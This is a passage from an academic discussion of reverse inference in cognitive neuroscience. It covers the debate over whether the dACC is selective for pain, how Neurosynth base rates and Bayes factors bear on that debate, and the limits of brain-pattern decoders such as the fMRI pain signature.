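Lieberman and Eisenberger compared pain with only three alternatives, which the title of their article does not mention. Other researchers have argued that the dACC is involved in fear, in learning what things are worth, or in controlling bodily functions such as heart rate. Yarkoni found significant links in Neurosynth between the dACC and fear, reward and autonomic control. Lieberman and Eisenberger had looked at some of these terms in a supplement. They found a smaller area for fear than for pain, and an area for reward that lay further forward and hardly overlapped with the area for pain.

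Yarkoni also compared pain with other terms, using only studies that mentioned one term and not the other. The dACC was active more often in studies of pain than in studies of emotion or touch, but he found no clear difference between pain and fear, autonomic control or salience. The salience result is a problem for Lieberman and Eisenberger, who thought they had ruled out salience as an alternative explanation. But these comparisons used only a few hundred studies, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

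In their reply, Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguished a strict sense of "selective", in which only pain activates the region, from the looser sense they had meant, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other processes of interest do. They said they could just as well have written "preferentially activated". They also pointed out that vision researchers call a patch of cortex selective for faces after testing only a few other kinds of picture.

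Yarkoni objected that the looser sense lets researchers choose the result by choosing which processes interest them. Someone who compared fear only with attention and salience could claim that the dACC is selective for fear. Yarkoni also argued that the analogy with vision research fails because vision researchers do not leave out categories they already know activate the same patch. Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that fear and autonomic control belong with pain in a family of distress-related processes, so they are not alternatives to it. Even if that is right, it supports a title about distress rather than pain.

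The looser sense is close to Machery's comparison of named processes and has the same weakness when researchers name only convenient rivals. Once Lieberman and Eisenberger accepted "preferentially activated", though, little disagreement about the data remained, because Yarkoni had agreed from the start that studies of pain report activation in parts of the dACC more often than many other studies do.

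Even that preference may partly reflect how easy it is to cause pain in a scanner. A heated probe on the skin reliably hurts, while a photograph intended to disgust people seldom disgusts them much. If the dACC had the same role in pain and disgust, studies of pain would still report activity there more often. Yarkoni suspects that this has happened, because pain scores higher than almost every other term across large parts of the brain, including regions that nobody connects with pain. A database of reported coordinates doesn't record how intense the experience was, so it offers no obvious way to correct for this.

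Wager, Atlas and colleagues, in *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), added evidence from outside Neurosynth. Recordings from individual neurons in the dACC show that some respond during attention, movement, foraging and the expectation of reward, and that only a small minority respond to pain. The region has about 550 million neurons, and Wager and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one or two words that describe them all.

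### Unequal base rates

In the worked example, Neurosynth's default priors made pain more probable than memory. The order reverses if the priors are the shares of studies that use each term:

| | Pain | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Posterior with a prior of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Share of studies using the term | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Posterior with that share as the prior | 0.10 | 0.22 |

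The region is twice as likely to be active in a study of pain as in a study of memory, but studies of memory are more than four times as common. A study chosen at random from those with activation in this region is therefore more than twice as likely to mention memory as pain.

Yarkoni showed the same effect with real data. With a prior of 3.5%, the posterior probability for pain peaked at 15% to 20%, in the posterior insula, and was no higher than 10% in most of the dACC. The posteriors for working memory and reward in the dACC were about as high. "Motor", which occurs in about 18% of studies, had a much higher posterior than pain, although pain had the higher z-score in most of the region. The posterior for fear never exceeded 5%, because only 2% of studies mention it.

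Wager and colleagues checked the figure for pain by hand. They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain and read the titles and abstracts of 240 of the 647 studies that reported activation within 8 mm of it. Only 12% of the studies were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a review of the field, reports that 19% were about attention, 12% each about emotion and memory, and 8% about language. Wager and colleagues concluded that the dACC is not especially selective for pain.

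Their count is a good reason not to infer pain from activity in the dACC, but a much weaker reason to deny that the region responds preferentially to pain. If pain is the topic of 3.5% of all studies and 12% of those with dACC activation, the Bayes factor is about 3.8. For memory, the share falls from 16% to 12%, which gives a Bayes factor of about 0.7, so activation makes memory slightly less probable. This comparison is rough because the base rates come from counting words, while the percentages for studies with activation come from people reading the studies and judging their topics. Still, pain and memory seem to have very different relationships with the region, even though each was the topic of 12% of the studies with activation. Lieberman and colleagues replied to the letter in the same journal, calling for "fair priors".

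Neither set of priors suits most reverse inferences. The share of studies that mention pain is the right prior for guessing the topic of an article drawn at random from the database, but researchers interpreting their own scans already know what their participants were doing. If a task involves only pictures, the prior for pain might be 1%, and a Bayes factor of 4 would raise it to just 4%. If the participants have a hot probe on their arm, the prior might be 90% and the posterior 97%. Yarkoni accepts that the database's frequencies are probably wrong too, since pain might be ten times as common in life as in imaging studies. He concludes that the choice of prior usually affects the posterior more than the scan does.

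### Rival measures of support

A process can have the highest Bayes factor and still have a low posterior, as pain does in the example. Conversely, with a prior of 0.9 and a Bayes factor of 0.5, the posterior is 0.82, so the process is probably engaged even though the activation is evidence against it.

Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that neuroscientists use both measures without discussing how they differ. Yarkoni ranks explanations by their posteriors, while Poldrack used the Bayes factor. In the philosophy of science the posterior measures the "firmness" of a hypothesis, and measures such as the Bayes factor express the increase in its firmness. There are several ways to measure the increase, and these do not always agree with one another. With the database's base rates as priors, the example gives:

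| Measure | Pain | Memory | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.10 | 0.22 | Memory |
| Posterior minus prior | 0.06 | 0.06 | Neither |
| Posterior divided by prior | 2.8 | 1.4 | Pain |
| Bayes factor | 3.0 | 1.5 | Pain |

"The best interpretation" of activity in a region therefore depends on which measure is used. Lieberman and Eisenberger could reasonably claim that the activity raises the probability of pain more than that of any other process, apart from the rivals they left out. Yarkoni could reasonably answer that other processes are still more probable than pain.

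Calzavarini and Cevolani call Lieberman and Eisenberger's step "strong reverse inference". In such an inference, researchers accept that a process occurred because it best explains the activation. Yarkoni thinks that activity in the dACC lets us conclude "almost nothing" about whether a particular study involved pain. Calzavarini and Cevolani think this verdict is unwarranted, partly because researchers have barely begun to discuss which measure a strong inference should use.

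However, choosing a different measure can change which explanation is best without making that explanation probable. In the example, pain is the best explanation on two measures, but its probability is still 0.10. Accepting a hypothesis as true requires a high posterior, so a strong reverse inference cannot rely on the Bayes factor alone. Yarkoni's verdict seems right about the dACC when researchers have no other evidence of pain. Calzavarini and Cevolani are right that it does not extend to every region and task, because a more selective region or a higher prior could make the posterior high enough.

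### What a word in an article measures

All of these calculations treat a word as a sign that a process took place. According to *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing*, which also used the database, Neurosynth links each term that is frequent in an article to every coordinate in that article. For example, *Organization of felt and seen pain responses in anterior cingulate cortex* (Morrison and Downing, 2007) studied both feeling pain and seeing it. Its Neurosynth entry links all 35 coordinates to "pain", without recording which came from people who were hurt. The entry is also linked to "conjunction", a statistical term that does not name a mental process.

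The coordinates also lose information. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories*, a study of how the brain moves between patterns of activity, notes that Neurosynth does not distinguish increases in activity from decreases or record their size. A region that reliably becomes less active during a task can therefore look like a marker of that task. Calzavarini and Cevolani add that the software cannot distinguish types of memory. Wager and colleagues mention that "salience" has several meanings and that some researchers call the dACC the anterior mid-cingulate cortex.

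If these errors were random, they would mostly make regions look less selective than they are. Suppose that a region is active in 40% of studies that engage a process and 10% of those that do not, so the true Bayes factor is 4. Suppose also that 60% of the studies that use the matching word engage the process, as do 15% of the studies that do not use it. The rates of activation are then:

With the word: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28

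Without the word: 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.145

The Bayes factor for the word is only 1.9, so some of the poor selectivity that critics find in databases may come from the words rather than the brain.

Errors that depend on the activation are more dangerous, because they can create a link where none exists. Suppose that a region is active in 10% of studies whether or not they involve pain, and that a database holds 400 studies of pain and 10,000 others. Of the others, 1,000 report activation in the region. Suppose also that the researchers behind 100 of these have read that the region is a pain area, and so mention pain when they explain their results. The database then has 500 studies that use the word "pain", and 140 of them (28%) report activation. Among the remaining 9,900 studies, the rate is 9%. The Bayes factor is 3.1, and it comes entirely from earlier reverse inferences repeated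 in the articles.

Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge a similar problem, that researchers are more likely to report activity where they expect it. Yarkoni considers this concern legitimate but overstated. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, whose authors include developers of Neurosynth, reports that the automatic maps agree reasonably well with maps that experts made by hand. This agreement is good evidence that the software extracts words and coordinates competently, but weaker evidence that topics match processes, because experts also choose studies by topic.

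Wager and colleagues read each article, which removes errors about words, but a study's topic can still differ from what its participants were doing. A study of memory for painful events might cause no pain, while a study of attention might use painful shocks to distract people. The control task also affects which brain activity a study reports. If a memory experiment and its control task both require people to read, subtracting the control activity should remove most of the activity due to reading. The article may mention reading, but its coordinates will show where the brain handles memory.

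### Newer tools

In 2026 researchers were using both the original Neurosynth and tools built to succeed it. A single careful review can take hundreds of hours, and researchers then often store the data where nobody else can use them. *Neurosynth Compose* (2026) describes a web platform that addresses this problem. Researchers choose and check the studies for an analysis themselves, and can share the collection with others. Someone studying pain could leave out an article that only discusses the pain of rejection.

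Selecting studies carefully should make the likelihoods more accurate, but it does not supply a prior. It also leaves fewer studies, so the estimates become less certain, as they do when researchers restrict the comparison to one kind of task.

Another tool, the software package NiMARE, includes Neurosynth among its methods, according to *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics* (2026), which compares such programs. The paper also describes Neurosynth's "decoder", which takes a map of the whole brain and returns the terms that match it. The map does not have to come from a task, and can instead show where in the brain a gene is active.

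The decoder ranks terms by how strongly their maps correlate with the user's map. This correlation measures how similar two maps are. It is not a posterior or a Bayes factor, and it can be high for several processes if they activate much the same regions. To turn it into evidence for a process, researchers would need to know how often maps from tasks with and without the process correlate as strongly with the term's map.

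*Neurofunctional Correlates of Emotional Dysregulation* (2026) combined results from many experiments on people who have difficulty controlling their emotions, then used the decoder in the original Neurosynth software to find terms that matched the resulting maps, as additional support for interpreting them. This support may be less independent than it looks, because the more than 14,000 studies in Neurosynth may include some of the combined experiments, whose own words would then have helped to produce the match.

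### Choosing a hypothesis to test

A matching term could still be useful as a suggestion. Calzavarini and Cevolani call it "weak reverse inference" when researchers treat an activation as a reason to investigate a process, without accepting that the process took place. They take the distinction between weak and strong forms from the philosophy of abduction, where some writers regard abduction as a way to justify a hypothesis and others as a way to find one. Calzavarini and Cevolani think critics of reverse inference have attacked the strong form and then dismissed both.

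One of their examples is a study by Xenophontos and colleagues, who measured the thickness of the cortex in 301 people with an abnormal number of sex chromosomes. Some regions were thicker or thinner in people with more extra chromosomes. To find out what these regions might do, the researchers compared the pattern with Neurosynth's maps for 50 topics and kept every topic with a correlation of at least 0.1 in either direction. A correlation of 0.1 means the two maps share about 1% of their variance, which could hardly justify a conclusion. The researchers treated these topics, which included emotion and attention, as suggestions for later studies.

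Pauli and colleagues (2016) used Neurosynth to divide the striatum into five zones and find the terms linked with each. They compared how often studies with and without a term reported activity in the zone, so they relied on likelihoods and not on base rates. They found the familiar link between the lower striatum and reward, but they also linked the posterior caudate with working memory and arithmetic, and the anterior putamen with language and empathy. Pauli and colleagues think that earlier researchers overlooked these other links because they concentrated on the cortex when they studied such abilities.

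Genon and colleagues (2017) went further and used BrainMap to propose a new mental process. They studied the left dorsal premotor cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps plan movements. One part of it was active in tasks that involved long-term memory, imagining objects or scenes, and deception. They suggested that all these tasks share some basic operation, which they described in 2018 as "sequential processing", or handling things in order. Calzavarini and Cevolani regard this as a creative inference because no study in the database had used that concept as a label.

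These examples concern what a region does, while the inference Poldrack criticised concerns what the participants in one experiment were thinking or feeling. A region can contribute to working memory without its activity being a good sign of working memory, so Pauli and colleagues could be right about the posterior caudate even if nobody can infer working memory from activity there.

The weak reading largely concedes the selectivity objection. Poldrack had already accepted this use of reverse inference in 2006, as Calzavarini and Cevolani acknowledge. Wager has similarly said that Neurosynth was meant to generate hypotheses, never to justify strong conclusions about what an activation means.

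Evidence that is far too weak to justify belief can still help researchers choose which explanations to test. Suppose that a team has many possible explanations for a result, each with a probability of 2%. If it tests them at random, it will need about 50 tests for each one that proves correct. If it tests only those that an activation supports with a Bayes factor of 3, their probability rises to 5.8% and the team will need about 17 tests, roughly a third as many.

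Using activation to choose which hypotheses to test saves effort only if the activation is selective. With a Bayes factor of 1, it would be no better than choosing at random. This is one reason why finding a hypothesis and justifying it cannot be completely separated, as Calzavarini and Cevolani accept. A weak reverse inference needs less support than a strong one, but it still needs some, and errors in the database can lead researchers to test the wrong hypotheses.

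The weak reading also defends the practice only if someone then tests the hypothesis with new evidence. It is easy to test whether the posterior caudate is involved in working memory, for instance by examining people with damage there. A role in "sequential processing" is harder to test, because almost any task involves doing things in order. A useful test would need two tasks that differ in how much they depend on order but are otherwise alike, and a prediction that this part of the premotor cortex will respond to the difference.

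Published studies often fall between the two forms. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) had 23 people choose between drugs with possible side effects, such as a 15% chance of insomnia or a 5% chance of depression. The same people also chose between lotteries in which they could lose the amount they would have paid to avoid each side effect. Suter and colleagues used Neurosynth to interpret the scans, and suggested that people calculate when they choose between lotteries, but that emotion and personal memories drive their choices between drugs.

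The participants' choices supported part of this interpretation without any reverse inference. Probabilities influenced choices between drugs less than they influenced choices between lotteries, which fits the idea that people calculate less when side effects are at stake. This does not show that the participants were remembering their own past, but Suter and colleagues could test that hypothesis by comparing people who have had insomnia with people who have not.

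## Inferring from activity patterns and networks instead of single regions

The statement "the striatum was active" reduces thousands of measurements to a single yes or no. Poldrack, Machery and Hutzler all reason from such statements, and many regions may seem poorly selective partly because researchers ignore much of each scan. In 2016, Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson proposed inferring mental processes from the activity of whole networks. Other researchers infer them from the fine pattern of activity across thousands of voxels, using a computer program trained to recognise the patterns that accompany different tasks.

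### When a combination is more selective than its parts

Suppose that two regions are each active in 60% of tasks that engage a process and in 20% of tasks that do not. Either region alone gives a Bayes factor of 3. The Bayes factor for finding both active depends on how often they are active in the same tasks:

| How the regions behave | Both active, process engaged | Both active, process not engaged | Bayes factor |
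|---|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 0.36 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Always together | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Independently if the process is engaged, together if not | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.8 |

The bottom row could arise if a rival process activates both regions at once. The combination is then less selective than either region alone. In general:

Bayes factor for both = Bayes factor for the first × P(second active | first active, COG) / P(second active | first active, not COG)

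Adding the second region therefore strengthens the inference only if, among tasks that activate the first region, the second is active more often when the process is engaged than when it is not.

A combination of regions can also be informative when each region alone is not. Suppose that each of two regions is active in half of all tasks, whether or not the tasks engage the process, but that both are active together in 45% of tasks that engage it and 5% of tasks that don't. Each region alone has a Bayes factor of 1, while the pair has a Bayes factor of 9. Neurosynth's association tests would not detect this because they analyze one voxel at a time.

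Some networks are no more selective than single regions. One example is the default mode network, which Quinlan and Cohen discuss in relation to the trolley experiments. Two unrelated processes can also combine to produce the same activity pattern as a third. If language activates two regions, and music activates one of them and memory the other, then remembering a tune could be mistaken for language processing.

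Twenty regions that are each either active or inactive have more than a million possible patterns, most of which will never appear in any database. Because researchers can't count how often each pattern occurs, they use a rule that adds up the evidence from many places in the brain.

### How a decoder works

A decoder is a program that predicts a task, a stimulus or a mental process from a pattern of brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the method with a simple experiment in which people look at stripes tilted in one of two directions:

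1. Researchers scan people while they look at the stripes, and label each scan with the direction.
2. They choose which voxels to use, such as those in the primary visual cortex. Each scan becomes a list of numbers, one for each voxel.
3. They give most of the scans and their labels to a computer program, which finds a weight for every voxel.
4. They apply these weights, unchanged, to the remaining scans and count how often the program predicts the right direction.
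5. They repeat the procedure with different scans left out, and compare the average accuracy with chance.

Most decoders in brain imaging are linear, which means that the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the activity in each voxel:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ is the activity in the first voxel, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. For example, if two voxels have weights of 2 and −1 and b is −1, a scan with activity of 3 and 2 scores 3, and a scan with activity of 1 and 3 scores −2. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line for two voxels and a plane for three. A common type of decoder, the support vector machine, places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest scans on either side.

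Researchers need to test the decoder on new scans because a scan may contain tens of thousands of voxels. With 20,000 voxels and 100 scans, a program can almost always find weights that separate the training scans perfectly, even if the labels are random. Weights fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on new scans.

Weiskopf describes an experiment by Kamitani and Tong, who trained a decoder on scans of people looking at stripes tilted at 45 or 135 degrees. They then showed people both sets of stripes at once and asked them to attend to one. The decoder identified the attended stripes with nearly 80% accuracy, although the picture was the same whichever set people attended to.

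If two conditions are equally common and a decoder makes mistakes equally often in both, an accuracy of *a* gives a likelihood ratio of *a*/(1 − *a*), so 80% accuracy gives a ratio of 4. Soon and colleagues tried to predict whether people would add or subtract two numbers, using brain activity recorded four seconds before they were aware of having decided. Their accuracy was 59%, which gives a ratio of only 1.4. As with Neurosynth's z-scores, a statistically significant result does not guarantee strong evidence.

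### Decoding what task someone is doing

In *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States* (2009), Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson tested whether a decoder trained on some people would work on others. They used scans of 130 people and eight tasks, including reading, judging rhymes and holding information in working memory. The decoder identified the right task for 80% of the people it had not been trained on, compared with 13% by chance.

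In slides from the Poldrack Lab that break this result down, accuracy was 75% using only voxels whose activity increased during the tasks and 51% using only those whose activity decreased. Decreases in activity can therefore also be evidence, though the usual form of reverse inference ignores them.

The slides also report a larger analysis of 26 tasks, with 482 images from 338 people. Its accuracy was only 47%, but its predictions were almost as strong evidence as the eight-task decoder's. If mistakes are spread evenly over the other tasks, the eight-task decoder gives each wrong answer about 3% of the time, so its prediction favours the named task over any particular alternative by about 28 to 1. With 26 tasks, the ratio is about 22 to 1. The accuracy is lower mainly because the prior probability is divided among more tasks.

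These decoders predict tasks, while reverse inference concerns mental processes. A decoder that recognises a rhyming task may depend on activity from processing speech sounds, but it could also depend on activity from reading, pressing buttons or anything else that distinguishes this task from the other seven.

### A signature of pain

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, looked for a pattern of brain activity that would show whether a particular person was in pain. In four studies with a total of 114 healthy people, they applied heat of varying intensity to the left forearm.

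In the first study, 20 people used a nine-point scale to rate how intense the heat felt. The researchers used Neurosynth to choose relevant brain areas, then found weights that predicted the ratings from activity in those areas. Their predictions for people left out of the training were off by about one point on average.

In the second study, they applied the same weights to 33 new people in a different scanner. They averaged each person's responses to heat the person called painful, and separately to heat called merely warm. The signature classified 93% of the painful averages as painful (its sensitivity) and 93% of the warm averages as not painful (its specificity). The likelihood ratio is 0.93/0.07, or about 13, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

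Suppose, however, that only 100 of 1,000 people are in pain. The signature would identify 93 of them, but would also give a positive result for 63 of the other 900. Someone with a positive result would therefore have a 93/156, or 0.60, probability of being in pain. Wager and colleagues report that 93% of positive results were correct, but that figure holds only when painful and warm conditions are equally common.

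The third study was a harder test. Its 40 participants had recently gone through a romantic breakup and still felt rejected. They received painful and warm stimuli and looked at photographs of their former partner and of a friend. The researchers kept the threshold from the first study, whereas for the second study they had chosen a new one to suit the new scanner.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Posterior with a prior of 0.1 |
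|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and warmth, second study | 93% | 93% | 13 | 0.60 |
| Pain and warmth, third study | 85% | 78% | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| Pain and rejection, third study | 85% | 73% | 3.1 | 0.26 |

The evidence is weaker in the third study, but rejection's closer resemblance to pain can explain only part of this, because the likelihood ratio for warmth fell almost as far. The old threshold may have suited the new participants less well. The averages were also noisier because each came from only eight stimuli, while in the second study each person's averages came from about 24 painful stimuli and 36 warm ones. A single moment of pain would probably give weaker evidence than any figure in the table.

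The signature did better when researchers used it to judge which of two scans of the same person showed more pain. It ranked physical pain above rejection 95% of the time. This test resembles Machery's comparison of named processes and has the same limitation. It always identifies one scan as showing more pain, even if neither condition hurts.

Looking at a former partner activated three regions associated with pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex, whose selectivity for pain Yarkoni disputed with Lieberman and Eisenberger. Yet the pattern within each region distinguished physical pain from rejection, with an average accuracy of 78% in comparisons of pain with rejection or warmth. This directly supports the use of patterns, because it shows that a region can respond to both kinds of distress and still contain evidence about which occurred.

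### Learning the link within an experiment

Del Pinal and Nathan (2017) argue in *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience* that inferring from patterns avoids the main objections to inferring from locations. Their example of inferring from locations is about mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Some psychologists take activity in areas thought to contain these cells as evidence that people understand others by simulating them. This argument works only if researchers already know what those areas do.

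Del Pinal and Nathan illustrate inference from patterns with an example from recognition memory. Suppose researchers disagree about whether a new task relies on recollection or only on familiarity. They could scan people during one task that clearly requires recollection and another that requires only familiarity, train a decoder to distinguish the two tasks, and apply it to scans from the disputed task. If the decoder returns "recollection" for 80% of scans that involve recollection and 20% of those that involve only familiarity, that output favours recollection by 4 to 1. Researchers can make this inference without knowing what any brain region does.

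As Weiskopf explains their argument, every reverse inference must satisfy a "linking condition", which requires independent evidence that the observed activity goes with one process rather than another. When researchers infer from a region, this evidence usually comes from other experiments, in which the region may have been active for many reasons. With a decoder, it can come from another part of the same experiment, with the same people and scanner. The argument also avoids localism, since the informative pattern may be spread across the whole brain.

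This improves on the trolley argument, which depended on what earlier studies had found about a few brain areas. A decoder could learn to distinguish distress from the application of a rule using data from the same participants who judge the dilemmas. But the inference still requires that the training tasks differ only in those two processes, and that distress produces much the same pattern in those tasks as in the dilemmas.

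A simple decoder also always returns one of the labels it was trained on. If people imagine the scene in detail and feel little distress, the decoder will still return either "distress" or "rule". A score far from the decision boundary does not rule out this error, because an unfamiliar process can also produce such a score. Researchers can add more labels, or reject patterns that resemble none of the training scans, but no list of labels is certain to be complete.

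### Evidence of a process and the function of a region

Weiskopf objects that decoding alone cannot solve the problem of reverse inference, and distinguishes two purposes the inference can serve. In predictive reverse inference, activity is a reliable sign of a process, whatever the activity itself does. In functional reverse inference, activity is a sign of a process because the active part of the brain produces that process.

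Suppose one region carries out a process and always triggers activity in a second region. Activity in either region is equally good evidence of the process, so both would serve for predictive inference, but only the region that carries out the process would serve for functional inference.

According to Weiskopf, most critics and defenders of reverse inference have assumed the functional kind without saying so. The distinction matters for decoders because they are built to predict accurately. Weiskopf's three objections concern what else researchers can learn from that accuracy.

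### Sensitivity to irrelevant differences

A decoder may distinguish two tasks because of differences that have nothing to do with the process of interest. If people press a button with the left hand in one task and the right hand in the other, activity in the motor cortex could be enough for perfect accuracy. Weiskopf says that Del Pinal and Nathan, and many imaging studies, rely on the principle that two tasks must involve different mental processes if a decoder can tell them apart. This principle is too strong, since people might use the same process on different material, such as remembering a face in one task and a house in the other.

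Excluding the motor cortex would solve only the problem with the buttons. Weiskopf notes that in the experiment with eight tasks, researchers could identify the task 30% to 50% of the time from activity in any one of dozens of small cortical regions. It is hard to believe that each region carries out the processes that distinguish the tasks. Researchers can also decode complex features of objects from the primary visual cortex, although there is little reason to think that this area uses those features in its computations.

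More powerful decoders can make the problem worse. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* concerns systems that use electrical signals from the scalp to recognise which movement a person is imagining. Visual cues biased the deep-learning models but not the standard ones. A system might therefore seem to recognise an imagined movement when it is partly recognising the cue.

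The weights are no better as a guide to what matters. Decoders are "global" in the sense that every voxel's weight depends on the other voxels in the sum. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two measurement channels:

channel 1 = signal + noise

channel 2 = noise

Consider a decoder that reads two channels, one containing a signal plus noise and the other containing only the same noise. The signal might indicate which task a person is doing, and the noise might come from the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, which leaves only the signal. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the channel without signal gets a weight of the same size as the channel with it.

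In a more complicated example, the empty channel has twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, and the empty channel has almost none. The best combination of the two raises the correlation to 0.92, because the empty channel helps to cancel noise in the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

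They also offer a correction for linear decoders, which replaces each channel's weight with a measure of how the channel varies with the decoder's output. In the simple example, the output is the signal. The first channel varies with the signal and the second does not, so the second gets a value of zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this correction to interpret magnetic recordings of brain activity in people making decisions.

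Weiskopf reports an objection by Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda that such misleading weights arise only when the signal is weak relative to the noise, and replies that researchers often do not know how strong the signal is. The size of the problem also depends on how similar the noise is in the two channels. If the second channel contains the shared noise plus unrelated noise with three times its variance, the best weight for that channel is only a quarter as large as the weight for the first. Large weights may be a reasonable guide in some data, but researchers cannot tell from the weights alone whether they are.

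*How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* presents decoding as a step toward "principled reverse inference", but also explains that a decoder's accuracy tests all the variables together, without showing which of them contribute significantly. An accurate decoder is therefore enough to infer that a person was probably in pain, but not that a particular region produced the pain. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness* notes that the pain signature includes some regions not clearly involved in detecting harm to the body.

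### Unstable weights

A decoder retrained on similar data may give voxels quite different weights. If two voxels contain the same information, for example, the decoder could give all the weight to one, all of it to the other, or half to each, and make the same predictions. Small chance differences in the data then determine which voxel looks important.

Researchers can make the weights more stable by penalizing complicated solutions, but this often lowers accuracy. Weiskopf cites a study by Rasmussen and colleagues in which stronger penalties raised the correlation between repeated weight maps from 0 to 0.5 but reduced accuracy from about 72% to 50%. Baldassarre and colleagues compared six kinds of decoder that use only some of the available voxels. The most accurate ones agreed on the five most important regions, but the total number of regions they included ranged from 10 to 106.

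Instability is a serious objection to reading functions from weights, but it matters much less for prediction, because two decoders with different weights can be equally accurate. Weiskopf grants that Del Pinal and Nathan could accept an unstable map, because they do not want to assign functions to regions. They would still need to check that different decoders give the same answer on the disputed task. Decoders that agree on the training tasks can disagree on a new one if they rely on different voxels.

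### Blindness to causes

Weiskopf's remaining objection is that a decoder does not represent causes. In an experiment on vision, the picture causes the brain activity, while the decoder infers the picture from the activity. The same method could predict a person's decision from earlier activity, which would mean inferring an effect from a possible cause. The decoder's weights have no causal meaning in either case. A region that causes a decision may receive a weight of zero if other regions provide the same information.

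Companies use similar programs to predict which customers are likely to leave. Weiskopf reports that these customers overlap by only about half with those a marketing appeal would persuade to stay. Likewise, the activity that best predicts a mental process might be a poor place to intervene on it.

In their fourth study, Wager and colleagues went beyond prediction by giving 21 people remifentanil, a powerful painkiller. The signature's response fell by 53% at the highest concentration of the drug, whether or not people knew they were receiving it. This is good evidence that the signature follows changes in pain or in the signals that cause it. But the signature could follow pain without causing it, and the drug acts on much of the brain. To show that a region in the signature produces pain, researchers would have to change activity in that region and see whether the pain changes.

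In *What Decoding Can't Do*, a short summary of the argument, Weiskopf concedes that decoders can be excellent at inferring which mental processes are occurring. All three objections are therefore compatible with successful predictive inference, though the problem of irrelevant differences, and only that one, could threaten it, and only when those differences do not accompany the process in new situations. Del Pinal and Nathan mainly want to know which processes a disputed task is likely to engage, so they can accept most of what Weiskopf argues.

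### Information that the brain does not use

Many researchers draw the stronger conclusion that a pattern of activity *represents* whatever they can decode from it. *Decoding the Brain* calls this the "decoder's dictum". *Canonical template tracking*, for instance, treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of the brain's representations. Ritchie and colleagues reject the dictum. They hold that a pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the brain uses the information, whereas a decoder tests only whether the information is there.

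The main example is the primary visual cortex, where neurons that prefer similar angles lie together in columns. Decoders can predict the angle of a set of stripes from activity in this area, but it is unclear how, because the voxels are at least as wide as the columns. Each voxel may contain slightly more neurons that prefer one angle than another. The decoder might instead depend on a large-scale bias across the map of the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the picture. Even when the brain is known to represent a property, the decoder may be using different information about that property than the brain does.

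Differences in decoding accuracy are also an unreliable guide to what different areas represent. Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but only 65% from an area called V5. Yet most neurons in V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. A failure to decode can be just as misleading. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in monkeys, although recordings from individual neurons showed that those areas represent it strongly.

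The strongest reply is that a linear decoder only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly what a neuron does. If a linear decoder can recover some information, another neuron could recover it in a single step. Many researchers therefore distrust more complicated decoders, which could extract information that is present in the brain but that no neuron could easily use.

Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear decoders are also "informationally greedy", since they can use almost any difference between conditions. The reply is also weak because neurons do not receive signals from voxels. A voxel reflects the combined activity of many neurons, so a sum that a computer can easily calculate from voxels may not be available to any neuron. Even if a neuron could recover the information, that would not show that any neuron does.

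Behaviour can provide some of the missing evidence. Williams and colleagues had people distinguish shapes, and decoded the type of shape from activity in two parts of the visual system. In the lateral occipital cortex, decoding worked when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. In earlier visual areas, decoding did not depend on accuracy in this way. This suggests that people's answers depended on information in the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues call such evidence valuable but insufficient, because the information in a region may correlate with what the brain uses without being in a form the brain can use.

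They put more trust in experiments that start from a psychological theory of how people decide. Carlson, Ritchie and their collaborators correctly predicted that people would categorise a picture faster if its brain pattern lay far from the decoder's boundary, just as an obvious case is easier to judge than a borderline one. The result links the structure of the pattern to behaviour, but it is still a correlation.

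The dictum's failure damages reverse inference less than it may seem. To infer that someone was in pain, a researcher needs activity that is much more common with pain than without it. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the rest of the brain uses that activity, unless they also want to claim what the activity is for.

### Applying a decoder to new tasks and people

A decoder's published accuracy comes from scans whose labels researchers already know. A reverse inference about a disputed task needs the likelihoods for that task, which may be very different. If accuracy falls from 90% in the training task to 60% in a new one, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.5, so using the original figure would greatly overstate the evidence.

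Some decoders transfer well between related conditions. Kamitani and Tong trained a decoder on people seeing one set of stripes, then used it to detect which of two sets people were attending to. Haynes and Rees showed each eye a different picture, so that people's experience switched back and forth between the two. A decoder predicted these switches about 80% of the time, and one trained on the pictures without any conflict did similarly well. In both experiments, the process the researchers wanted to detect involved the same visual material as the training.

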